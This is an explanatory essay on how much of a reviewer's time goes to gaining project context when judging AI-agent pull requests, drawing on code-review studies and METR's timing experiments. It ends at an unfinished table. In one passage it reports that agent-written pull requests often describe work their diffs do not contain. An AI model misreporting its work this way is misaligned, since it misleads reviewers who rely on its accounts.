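# Context acquisition as the hidden cost of reviewing long AI agent work

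## What must a reviewer know before judging an agent's work?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it goes into the product. Until recently the author was nearly always a colleague, but now it is often an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. A person is still responsible for the result. The agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a codebase (all of a project's source code and related files, with their history). A maintainer, who regularly works on that codebase and decides what goes into it, merges or rejects the pull request. To decide well, a reviewer must know the project, and one who doesn't has to learn about it first.

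*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a change to OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. The change touches ten files and lets users run jobs on a cluster of machines using Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. A person wrote it, but suppose that an agent had, and that the reviewer is a capable engineer who has just joined the project.

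The description attached to the change is fairly good, covering how the new code starts, monitors and stops a job and listing four pieces of work still to do, but it leaves out much of what the newcomer needs. It explains the purpose of the change only by naming a separate planning document. It mentions that the code controls Spark by sending Linux commands over a remote connection, but not why the author chose that method or what else they tried. Two existing functions may now return more information than before, which could affect any code that calls them, and finding that code means searching beyond the ten files. The newcomer also doesn't know the project's habits. One reviewer asked whether a line should first test that a job's status exists, and the answer depends on what the project expects such code to supply, which may not be written down anywhere.

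Another reviewer approved the change but asked where jobs would read and write their data, because Spark did not then support Swift, OpenStack's own storage service. Nothing in the ten files would have prompted that question, but the reviewer already knew about the limitation. The engineer who joined on Monday would probably not have thought to ask.

A reviewer needs context, which is knowledge about the project that the change itself does not contain. It includes purpose, the reasons behind the design, conventions, dependencies and history.

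### Understanding as the hard part of review

The best-known evidence that context is the main difficulty in reviewing comes from Microsoft. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams as they reviewed real changes, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They had not planned to ask about understanding, but it came up more clearly than any other difficulty. When interviewees complained about scheduling or lack of time, the researchers could always trace the complaint back to a problem with understanding. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time".

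In the survey, 798 of the programmers (91%) said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One said that even a small change in unfamiliar code often forces a reviewer to "read through much more code than that being reviewed". 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. The survey collected opinions and did not time any reviews, so the tester's "most of the reviewing time" remains one person's impression.

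In Bacchelli and Bird's study of code review, 44% of the programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small logic errors. Comments on tidying the code were twice as common. The programmers also said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other aim of review. Bacchelli and Bird infer that reviewers find few deep defects largely because they do not understand the changes well enough. This is plausible, but it rests on survey answers and comment counts rather than an experiment.

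What exactly do reviewers lack? Pascarella and colleagues took 900 discussion threads that began with a reviewer's question, from three large open-source projects, and sorted them into seven information needs. Reviewers wanted to know:

- whether an alternative solution would be suitable
- whether they had understood the code correctly
- why the author had made the change
- how the change fits the surrounding code
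- whether it is necessary
- whether it calls for specialist expertise
- whether the author should split it into smaller changes

The first two needs on the list were the most prominent. In one thread, a reviewer worried that a set of tests would crash if an access key was missing. The author replied that another method already sets a default key when none exists, and offered to add an explicit error for the remaining case. Because of this short reply, the reviewer did not have to search through code that was not on the screen.

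The threads record only what reviewers chose to ask, not what they looked up for themselves, which is evidently a good deal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) describes reviewers at one company who opened the original request in the issue tracker to find out what a change was for; one asked aloud, "what are we trying to solve here, really?" According to *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), earlier research found that the reason for a change is what reviewers most need to know to understand it, and that they rely mainly on the description for it.

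When an agent writes the code, the description of the change and the option of asking the author are both less useful to a reviewer. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical agent's pull request consists of the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed) and a description generated by the agent. It omits the files the agent inspected, the alternatives that failed, and the basis for any claim that the code works. The paper cites an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch was a description of work that the diff did not contain. It adds four needs to the seven older ones that matter more when an agent is the author: evidence that the change was tested, the change's wider impact and completeness, agreement between description and code, and a record of which model wrote the change and from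 what instructions.

The colleague who started the agent may be available to answer questions but may know little more than the reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company, lists a lack of author stewardship among the reasons AI-assisted code burdens reviewers. An older trial, the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), gives some idea of what reviewing without a reachable author is like, because its outside programmers had no contact with the scientists whose code they reviewed. All but one said they missed the usual working relationships and the sense of the scientists' goals and priorities, and they would have preferred a conversation, partly to learn the context of the code.

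### Review time as context plus checking

Pascarella and colleagues argue that reviewers with the necessary information at hand could spend their effort on evaluating code instead of on collecting what is missing. A simple sum expresses the same division:

T = C + V

T is the working time a reviewer spends on a change. C is context acquisition, the work of gaining or regaining the project knowledge needed to judge the change. V is checking, the rest of review, in which the reviewer uses that knowledge to decide whether the work is right and acceptable. C falls as familiarity rises, where familiarity means how much of the needed context the reviewer already holds. A maintainer who has not opened a module for a year has to regain some of that context.

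For the OpenStack change, C includes finding the planning document, tracing which code calls the two altered functions, and learning what the project expects of code that runs jobs. V includes reading the ten files, working out what happens when a job fails, and deciding whether the four unfinished items can wait. Reading the change counts as checking because every reviewer has to do it, including a maintainer who knows the project thoroughly. A very long pull request is therefore slow to review even when C is zero.

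General skill is different from familiarity with a project. A Spark specialist who is new to OpenStack will read the Spark code quickly and may need less time for both parts of the sum. But experience with Spark won't help them know what calls a particular function in somebody else's project.

The sum simplifies real reviewing in two ways. Reviewers alternate between learning and judging, as when they notice a suspicious line, look up what it connects to, and come back. The more serious problem is that a reviewer can skip the learning counted in C. Some of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees admitted that they look for obvious bugs in code outside their own area, and a senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. Such reviews are quick because the reviewer has skipped most of the work, so comparing review times is informative only if the reviews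 are of similar quality.

### Why the cost rarely appears in records

Review tools log when an author submits a change, when reviewers comment and when somebody approves. They don't record how long a reviewer spends reading files that the change doesn't touch. The times that researchers extract from these logs are mostly elapsed times. Pascarella and colleagues found that the median time to get a reply to a reviewer's question was seven hours, but the reviewer may have spent those hours on something else.

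The other reason is that familiar reviewers acquired the context earlier, during work that wasn't counted as review. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) treats context building as a distinct phase of review. Reviewers shortened this phase when they had helped write the issue behind a change or had attended planning meetings with its author. In two of the reviews, they skipped it because they already had the context. Timing those two reviews would have given a C of about zero, leaving out the planning meetings and perhaps years of earlier work on the same code.

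This matters more in 2026 than it did a few years ago because agents now produce code faster than firms can review it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools at different times, using records from an analytics platform on which companies track their engineering work. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that in the November version of the study, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted coding agents.

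We can't tell from that figure how much of the increase is due to context. It includes time spent waiting for a reviewer to become free, and the August version of the paper also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which would lengthen review even for people who know the code well. A more useful figure in Woodruff's account is that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Firms mostly avoid the cost by giving the work to reviewers for whom C is low, so we can learn little from their records about what would happen if agents produced more code than those people could read and the rest went to outsiders.

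### The claim to be tested

The claim is that reviewers unfamiliar with a project spend most of their time rebuilding context, so for them C is greater than V.

Since hardly anyone logs C, the practical way to estimate it is to give the same work to an outsider and to somebody who knows the project. Call the outsider's time divided by the insider's time r. If both need the same time for checking, and the insider needs almost none for context, then the insider's whole time is V and the share of the outsider's time that goes into context is

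C / T = 1 − 1/r

If an outsider's extra review time all goes to acquiring context, an outsider who takes twice as long as an insider spends half the time on context. One who takes five times as long spends 80% on it, and one who takes 1.25 times as long spends only 20%. Context therefore takes up most of an outsider's time only if outsiders take more than twice as long as insiders.

Both assumptions can fail, and the resulting errors go in opposite directions. Insiders usually have to look something up too, which makes the formula understate the outsider's share. Outsiders may also be slower at checking, perhaps because they are less skilled or less sure of their judgement. The formula then counts slow checking as context and overstates the share. A good comparison would match the two groups on general skill.

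Some of the most useful comparisons come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to do tasks under test conditions so that it can measure how long each task takes a human. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

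The time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. The baseliners in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lack context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and warns that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need in an ordinary job. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for somebody who arrives knowing little about the project, and an unknown part of that time is C. METR has also timed outsiders and maintainers on the same tasks, and the outsiders were much slower. But both groups were writing code themselves, and the ratio between their times may not hold for reviewing it.

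## How much of developers' time goes into understanding existing code?

Estimates of how much time programmers spend understanding code go back to the 1970s and are usually about half or more. Xia, Bao and colleagues put the share at 58% in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), the largest of the studies described here. They collected their data around 2016, long before AI agents wrote much code, from people who were building and maintaining software, mostly on projects they already worked on. We therefore need to know what the 58% consists of before applying any of it to reviewers.

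### Two weeks of mouse clicks and keystrokes

Xia and colleagues invited all 410 developers on seven commercial projects at two outsourcing companies in China, and 83 agreed to have logging software on their computers for ten working days. After dropping five people with unusually short or long hours, the researchers had 3,148 hours of activity from 78 developers. The projects used Java or C# and ranged from 300,000 to 11 million lines of code.

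One of the five people dropped from the study had logged 96 hours in the two weeks, more than anyone else. He said he was new to the team and was working long days to get to know the project. Removing him made sense in a study of ordinary working time, but his two weeks were probably the purest example of context acquisition in the data.

The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in code editors, web browsers and document readers. It grouped them into bursts separated by pauses of more than a second. Typing code counted as editing, and searching or browsing through files counted as navigation. Comprehension included inspecting a program's output, stepping through the program in a debugger, and moving the mouse over a page without clicking, as people often do when they read. It also included every pause of between one second and five minutes, on the assumption that the developer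 was reading or thinking. The researchers treated longer pauses as breaks and filtered out news, shopping and similar websites.

By this measure, developers spent 57.6% of their time on comprehension, 24.0% on navigation, 5.0% on editing and 13.4% on other things. The average share spent on comprehension ranged from 51.8% to 64.1% across the seven projects. Xia and colleagues report navigation separately because researchers disagree about whether it is part of comprehension. If it is included, the comprehension total is about 82%.

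Developers spent nearly half of their comprehension time in a web browser. In a sample of 3,000 web pages they opened, 43% were for solving technical problems and 24% were for testing or debugging the web applications they were building. One developer, puzzled by a database error, reworded his search twice before he found a useful answer about how Java programs connect to databases. He was trying to understand something, but the answer didn't give him context, meaning knowledge of this particular project, because it would have been just as useful on another company's project.

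The share of time developers spent on comprehension fell with experience, from 66.4% for those with less than three years in the profession to 56.0% for those with three to five years and 44.4% for those with more than five. Experience here means years of programming, not years on the project. One senior developer who had worked on more than 20 projects could often guess from a requirements document what the code would look like, but still expected a new kind of project to take a lot of study. The developer was surprised by the overall result because senior developers also review code and design systems, which requires them to understand more.

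Developers maintaining released software spent 63.2% of their time on comprehension, compared with 53.5% for those building new products. One interviewee blamed staff turnover during maintenance, when as many as half the team might leave and their replacements had to learn the code. The paper gives the same two percentages for Java and C#, so one pair is probably a misprint. Weighting the project averages by number of participants gives about 62% for Java and 54% for C#, so the languages do seem to differ too. But nearly nine in ten participants on maintenance projects used Java, and about eight in ten on new products used C#, so it's hard to tell whether the language or the stage of the project made the difference.

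The researchers also replayed 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, to see what had taken so long. They attributed 46% of the sessions at least partly to missing or inadequate code comments, and 40% to missing or unclear documents. Five of the ten developers they interviewed also mentioned unfamiliarity with the business that the software served, but the researchers attributed no sessions to that cause, perhaps because it is hard to see in a recording. One developer spent more than two hours on a short, unclear description of how to transfer a fund, which someone who knew the business might have understood in a few minutes.

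### Where the other figures come from

Xia and colleagues adapted their method from *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015), which put the share of developers' time spent understanding code at 70%. The 18 volunteers in the 2015 study were students and professionals working in an editor called Pharo on their own projects, which they presumably knew well. One person contributed 45% of the 197 hours of data.

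Pauses longer than a second account for 65.5 of the 70 percentage points attributed to understanding. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed programmers were understanding code during these pauses, and that a programmer might have been looking at a phone. They counted time outside the editor, about 8%, separately and regarded it mainly as interruption, although they accept that programmers may have spent some of it reading documentation. Xia and colleagues would have counted such reading as comprehension.

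A third figure, 35%, comes from a laboratory study by Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*. It is the share of time that developers spent on the mechanics of moving within and between files, although both of the later studies cite it as the share spent on understanding. The developers spent about a fifth of their time reading code, another fifth editing it, a quarter searching and following connections in the code, a tenth testing, and 6% reading documentation for Java's libraries. If we count reading, searching and documentation as understanding, the total is about half.

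Ko and colleagues gave ten experienced Java programmers 70 minutes to fix bugs and add features in a 503-line painting program that had no comments or documentation. Unlike the participants in the two field studies, all ten were new to the code. On average, 88% of a programmer's searches led to nothing useful later in the task, and each programmer spent 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. Eight of the nine who tried to fix a scrolling fault saw that the canvas was only partly painted and searched for a method with "paint" in its name, but the method they found was unrelated to the fault.

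A developer who knew the program could presumably have avoided much of this, so those 25 minutes are the closest these studies come to measuring context acquisition. But no such developer did the same tasks for comparison, and even developers who know a program sometimes look in the wrong file.

The older claim that understanding takes half of maintenance time comes largely from a report by Fjeldstad and Hamlen from the early 1980s. Rugaber (1995) reports in *Program Comprehension* that they found comprehension took 47% of the time spent on enhancements and 62% of the time spent on corrections. They counted reading documentation, scanning source code and understanding the changes to be made as comprehension. Some of that time must have gone into working out what the new request meant, which programmers have to do however well they know the code.

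People have also broadened the estimate as they repeated it. Fjeldstad and Hamlen's percentages apply to maintenance, but Minelli and colleagues cite them to claim that comprehension takes half of developers' time in general. Rugaber gives estimates of 50% to 75% for maintenance's share of software effort. On those numbers, understanding code during maintenance would take between a quarter and just under half of all software effort. Citations of a 1989 IBM article by Corbi also vary. *Program Understanding*, a page on a programming wiki, cites it for "up to 50%" of maintenance effort, while Xia and colleagues list it among sources for more than half.

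Siegmund writes in *Program Comprehension* (2016) that the large amount of time developers need to understand code has stayed constant for thirty years. That may be true, but these percentages can't establish a trend because researchers have defined understanding so differently.

### One hour of work, counted six ways

To see how much the definition matters, suppose that a developer spends an hour fixing a bug. The numbers are invented:

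- 4 minutes typing code
- 12 minutes searching and moving between files
- 12 minutes reading the project's code without touching the keyboard or mouse
- 8 minutes thinking about what to write next, also without touching them
- 8 minutes running the program and inspecting values inside it
- 10 minutes reading web pages about an error message
- 6 minutes reading the project's requirements

| What counts as understanding | Minutes | Share of the hour |
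|---|---|---|
| Everything except typing | 56 | 93% |
| The rule used by Xia and colleagues, which leaves out searching and moving between files | 44 | 73% |
| The same rule without thinking about what to write next | 36 | 60% |
| The same rule without that thinking or running the program | 28 | 47% |
| The rule used by Minelli and colleagues, which covers pauses and inspection inside the editor | 28 | 47% |
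| Only reading the project's own code and requirements | 18 | 30% |

The developer's work is the same in every row, but the share of time counted as understanding code ranges from 30% to 93%, depending on the rule. Two of the rules give 47%, although they count largely different activities.

Pauses are the hardest part to classify. If a developer spends 12 minutes reading and 8 minutes planning in the editor, a log of mouse and keyboard events records only 20 minutes without input. When Xia and colleagues shortened the minimum pause they counted to half a second, the measured share of time spent on comprehension rose to 61%, and when they lengthened it to a second and a half, the share fell to 53%.

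The researchers checked the software's labels by going through four hours of screen recordings with each of two developers. The resulting shares differed from the software's by less than a quarter of a percentage point. However, the developers were looking at stretches of work that the software had already divided and labelled, which may have encouraged them to agree. The check also covered only eight of more than three thousand hours.

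Running a program is also hard to classify. Xia and colleagues count inspecting a program's output as comprehension, whereas Ko and colleagues put testing in its own category. For a reviewer, the classification depends on the purpose, even though the actions can be the same. Running the existing program to learn what it does is context acquisition, and running the changed version to find out whether it works is checking.

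### What the shares can tell us about reviewers

A reviewer writes comments and perhaps a few suggested edits, and spends the rest of the time reading, searching, running things and thinking. The logging rules would therefore count nearly all of a code review as comprehension or navigation, even for a maintainer who knew every file. In the sum T = C + V, comprehension as these studies define it includes most of C and most of V, so 58% should not be read as the share of review time that goes into context.

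The developers' own comprehension time also combined learning a part of the project for the first time, refreshing their memory of code they had once known, and reading what a colleague had changed the day before. Only the first two are context acquisition. The logs can't separate the three, and they don't show how the balance shifts over the months a newcomer takes to learn a project.

The share of time developers spend on understanding code can also change when the amount of time doesn't. If two developers each need 30 minutes to understand a module, and one then types for 10 minutes while the other types for 30, their comprehension shares are 75% and 50%. This could explain some of the gap between junior and senior developers.

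One worry about the formula 1 − 1/r is that insiders need time for context too, and the studies lend this some support. People working on their own projects spent a great deal of time reading and looking things up, and some of that time probably went on regaining context. The most useful recordings would show how outsiders spend their extra time, and METR's annotated recordings of its baseliners come closer to that than any of these logs.

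These percentages are now historical. In *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code* (2025), Ko, Myers and colleagues leave open whether language models will reduce the time developers spend navigating code. They expect comprehension to become more important, because someone has to notice the models' mistakes. The large share of time spent on web searches in 2016 is probably the most dated figure, since developers can now ask a model many of the same questions.

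Editing took 5% of those developers' time, so a tool that only did the typing would have saved them about three minutes an hour. Agents save more because they also do much of the searching and reading that used to come before the typing. In 2016, a developer had usually done that reading, and learned something about the project from it, by the time there was a change to review.

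## How much slower are outsiders than maintainers at the same task?

The most direct comparison comes from a small experiment METR ran on its own code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed outsiders and maintainers on the same issues (requests to fix or change something in a project). They took five recent issues from an internal repository of data-analysis code and split one that contained two unrelated requests, making six tasks. The maintainers were METR staff who had to resolve these issues anyway as part of their jobs, and the outsiders were METR's contract baseliners.

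Maintainers graded each solution as if they were reviewing a pull request. A score of 1 meant that they could merge it as it stood, and 0.75 that they could merge it despite small quibbles. A score of 0.25 meant that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. METR has times from both groups for four of the six tasks:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Outsider's time | Outsider's score | Outsider's time ÷ maintainer's time | Share of outsider's time saved at maintainer speed |
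|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 94% |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 82% |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 93% |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 95% |

The last column is 1 − 1/r, the share of an outsider's time that would have been saved by working at the maintainer's speed. On Issue 1 this was 76 of 81 minutes, or 94%, and on Issue 8 it was 93 of 113 minutes, or 82%. Across all four issues the maintainers needed 35 minutes and the outsiders 356, about ten times as long. If context explained the whole difference, acquiring it would take up far more than half of an outsider's time.

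The times are rough. The maintainers' figures look rounded, but even if the fix for Issue 1 took ten minutes, the outsider was still eight times slower and the share is still 88%. The outsider on Issue 8 spent nearly two hours on a solution that needed more work, so the true gap there is wider than the table shows. The outsider on Issue 9 worked on a slight variant of the maintainer's task. Each issue also has only one outsider time, and METR (2026) acknowledges that baseline times vary a great deal. None of this could plausibly turn a tenfold gap into a twofold one. It's much less clear what the outsiders were doing in the extra time.

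### Missing context or missing skill?

Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer added them in under five minutes, while the outsider took more than an hour and a half, and the maintainers still had quibbles with the result. Someone who knows the ten files can write the comments almost as fast as they can type, but an outsider has to work out what each file does. Issue 8 consists of a title and one sentence about how the project's "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data many times.) A maintainer would presumably know which weights the issue meant and where they belonged in the code.

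Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from earlier bugs in the same package and quickly finds the right code. The maintainer also knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

The baseliners lacked some general knowledge as well as context. They asked questions such as "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a widely used tool for tracking data files and the steps that produce them, and bootstrapping is a textbook statistical method. An engineer who knew both would have been faster on these issues even without knowing METR's repository, but the formula counts the time spent learning them as context.

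Differences in skill can be large. In *47*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2026), David Rein of METR describes a short data-processing script that takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and somebody more junior perhaps 15 to 30. That ratio is roughly the same as on Issue 8, even though the script involves no project to learn. Rein was giving a rough illustration, and METR's baseliners are not juniors. But he also mentions that METR matches people to tasks by hand, and that a baseliner may never have used a tool the task depends on. METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. Its own maintainers may be faster too, even on code they have never seen.

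The maintainers may have had another advantage, because the issues came from their own work. If the person who fixed a fault had also discovered it, they had done some of the diagnosis before the timing began. Another maintainer who knew the repository equally well but hadn't seen the fault might have needed 15 minutes instead of five.

### What the recordings show

METR staff also watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts at METR's ordinary test tasks, which it designs to need little context, and noted how people spent their time. On tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic).

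Time spent on the instructions or on port forwarding isn't context acquisition, because the instructions are part of the test and port forwarding works the same way on every project. Both slowed people down even when there was almost no codebase to learn.

We can use the recordings to make a cautious estimate for Issue 1. We subtract 11 minutes for instructions and submission (about three-quarters of a 15-minute task) and 20 minutes for recalling general knowledge (a quarter of the total). That leaves about 45 of the 76 extra minutes, or 55% of the outsider's whole time, compared with 94% before these deductions. The allowances come from different tasks, and "over 25%" could mean considerably more than a quarter, so the estimate shows only that context could still account for most of the time after generous deductions.

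A side experiment by Kwa and colleagues gets closer to separating context from skill. In one standard task, baseliners took 24 minutes to search a collection of folders for a fact from a particular report. When the researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped naming the report in the question, the time rose to 53 minutes.

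Both versions had the same answer and required much the same skills. The second version removed only the information about where to look, and this more than doubled the time. This is only one task, and real projects don't usually name their folders at random, but a newcomer to a real codebase has a milder form of the same problem because they can see the names but don't yet know what they refer to.

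### Albanie's onboarding argument

Samuel Albanie, in a comment on METR's paper, attributes the gap mainly to onboarding, or getting to know a new project. On this account, the maintainers were fast because they had already spent a great deal of time on the code, its past issues, the team's discussions and its tools. They could use that knowledge on every issue they resolved, while the contractors had to do their onboarding during the task. Albanie uses "~10x" as a rule of thumb for the benefit of knowing a codebase deeply.

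Suppose a maintainer spends 40 hours learning a repository and later resolves 400 issues in it. Spread over those issues, the learning adds six minutes to each, so a five-minute fix takes 11 minutes in all. If the maintainer resolves only 20 issues before leaving, it adds two hours to each, which is more than any of METR's outsiders spent in total.

Albanie raises two objections to this reading. The sample is small, and METR selects its employees for being good at this kind of work, so they would keep some of their speed on an unfamiliar project. A third problem is that the experiment measures the extra time outsiders need to do a task without onboarding, not the time onboarding would take. A contractor who spends 76 extra minutes on Issue 1 has learned enough to fix Issue 1 and perhaps little else, while the maintainers' much broader knowledge must have taken far longer to acquire. The extra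 time is therefore the relevant measure for a reviewer who sees a project once, but not for one who is going to stay.

An experiment could test the argument by giving one outsider a series of issues from the same repository. If that person finished the later issues much faster than the first, and a new outsider of equal skill was slow on those later issues, context would explain the difference. Albanie asks for a similar, detailed study comparing the time people spend on onboarding with the time they then spend on tasks.

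The comment is mainly a forecast about AI. Albanie argues that agents take in information much faster than people do, but that developers don't give them most of what human staff see. Once developers do, agents should improve quickly on work that depends on context. The missing information includes chat threads with other developers, emails, future plans, priorities and records of conversations. METR's contractors presumably had no access to most of that either. Some of the context a maintainer uses is not in the repository, so an outsider can't acquire it by reading code for longer.

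### Short fixes make the gap look larger

On the four issues, the outsiders took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. The extra time varied little, even though one issue took a maintainer four times as long as the others. Perhaps outsiders needed about 80 minutes to learn their way around this repository, whatever the task. If so, the ratio of ten is largely a result of choosing five-minute fixes.

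The longest of METR's six tasks took a maintainer 235 minutes, and there is no outsider time for it. If an outsider needed an extra 80 minutes, the total would be 315 minutes, only 1.3 times the maintainer's time, and context would account for 25% of the outsider's work instead of 94%. This estimate is speculative because three of the four maintainer times are identical, so we can't tell from the data whether the extra time stays constant or grows with the task. A four-hour change probably requires understanding more of the project than a five-minute one.

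Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the codebase. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes. They took between two and three hours on each of two issues estimated at one to four hours, within the estimated range.

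Outsiders mostly overran the estimated times on quick fixes, not on long ones. But those estimates are guesses, and the size of the overrun depends on how we read "under 15 minutes". The researchers converted it to 3.9 minutes, which means the typical outsider took about eight times as long as estimated. If the true figure was close to 15 minutes, the outsider took only about twice as long.

A maintainer can often judge a change in less time than it took to write, so the fixed time an outsider needs to get oriented in the code would add proportionally more to a review than to writing the change. But a reviewer may not need to learn as much as someone writing the fix. When maintainers and contractors scored the submissions in this experiment, the gap between them was much smaller than it had been for writing the code.

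### Why METR compares its time horizons to a new hire

The experiment also changed how METR interprets its measurements of AI. METR gave the same issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The strongest, o1, had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have succeeded at nearly all five-minute tasks. Yet it scored zero on all eight attempts at Issue 11, which asked for comments in ten files.

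That failure on Issue 11 would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. Across the issues, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times were reasonably consistent with how often the models succeeded, but the maintainers' times were not. Like the contractors, the models were new to the repository, but the two groups struggled in different ways. The models knew what DVC and bootstrapping were but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

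These results help explain why METR likens its time horizons to the work of a new hire or contractor. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work on a familiar project. We can't work out how much of that work the model could do by dividing the time horizon by ten, because METR chooses tasks that need little context. Someone who already knew the project would have less of an advantage on those tasks than on METR's internal issues.

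*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects to that choice. METR could have kept the context in its tasks and used baseliners who already knew it. The paper argues that removing the context means METR compares people and models in conditions unlike most software development, where workers have had time to learn a messy environment. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict when AI could replace experienced staff. Low-context times are still useful for estimating what an agent or a contractor can do in the first hour on a project.

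### Familiarity among people who already know the project

METR's best-known trial of human developers included no outsiders. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The developers supplied 246 real issues, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

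The tools are now old, and the trial included no outsiders, so it can't give a value for r. It is still useful because the developers knew some of their issues better than others. For issues in the second half of the trial, they rated beforehand their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on issues where they had a lot of experience and on those where they could work mostly from memory.

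One explanation is that AI saves people from having to find things out, which helps little when they already know them. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares changes) for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another developer thought AI could not possibly do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions about such subgroups. The ratings also concern types of task, so they reflect both general skill and familiarity with the project.

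The developers' comments illustrate what familiarity consists of. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor and picked the wrong place to make edits. Another described a line of code that had to stay because older data or programs still depended on it, an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacked this information, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it. A reviewer new to that project could easily approve a change that deleted the line.

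Even these veterans didn't know every part of their repositories. One learned from an AI tool about a helper function for tests that the developer "didn't even know existed". Maintainers of a large project are partly outsiders to the areas they don't work on. METR's five-minute fixes in its own repository are probably close to the most favourable case for an insider, while the issues in this trial took two hours on average. If an outsider needed 80 extra minutes on a two-hour issue, acquiring context would take up 40% of the outsider's time. An outsider may need more than 80 minutes in these repositories, which average 1.1 million lines of code.

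METR (2026) tried to update the trial with newer tools and a larger group but considers the results unreliable. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from joining. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any single task took.

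METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. The update can't establish whether AI still helps least on the work developers know best, because the missing tasks are not a random sample. The new recruits also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, so comparing them with the original developers wouldn't separate the effect of familiarity from differences between the projects.

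## Are outsiders also slower and less reliable at reviewing?

Outsiders are slower at reviewing too, but the gap is much smaller than it is for writing code. METR's contractors took about ten times as long as its maintainers to fix the same issues. In the same experiment, Kwa and colleagues recorded how long people from both groups took to review and score the AI models' solutions. Contractors needed 8 minutes per submission on average and maintainers 3.5. An outsider's time divided by an insider's is therefore about 2.3, which gives a context share of

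C / T = 1 − 3.5/8 = 56%

This is the most direct estimate we have for reviewing, and it only just supports the claim that context takes up most of an outsider's time. If the contractors had been one minute quicker, the share would have been exactly half.

Kwa and colleagues recorded scoring times because an agent saves money only if using it, including review, costs less than having a maintainer do the work. For very small jobs, a contractor's review could use up the saving. Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes to fix, less than the eight minutes a contractor needed for an average review. Easier issues were generally quicker to score, though, so the comparison is a little unfair to the contractors.

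### Scoring many attempts at the same issue

As with the times for writing fixes, some of the contractors' extra 4.5 minutes probably came from a lack of general knowledge, which would make the 56% too high.

But the experiment also made context unusually cheap. The three AI models made between 15 and 31 attempts at each issue, and somebody who scores many attempts at one issue has to learn the relevant code only once. The paper doesn't say how the contractors divided up the submissions. To see how much this could matter, suppose that contractors check as fast as maintainers, that maintainers need no context, and that contractors do all their learning during the first submission they score:

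| Attempts at one issue scored by the same contractor | Extra minutes in total | Length of the first review | Context as a share of the first review |
|---|---|---|---|
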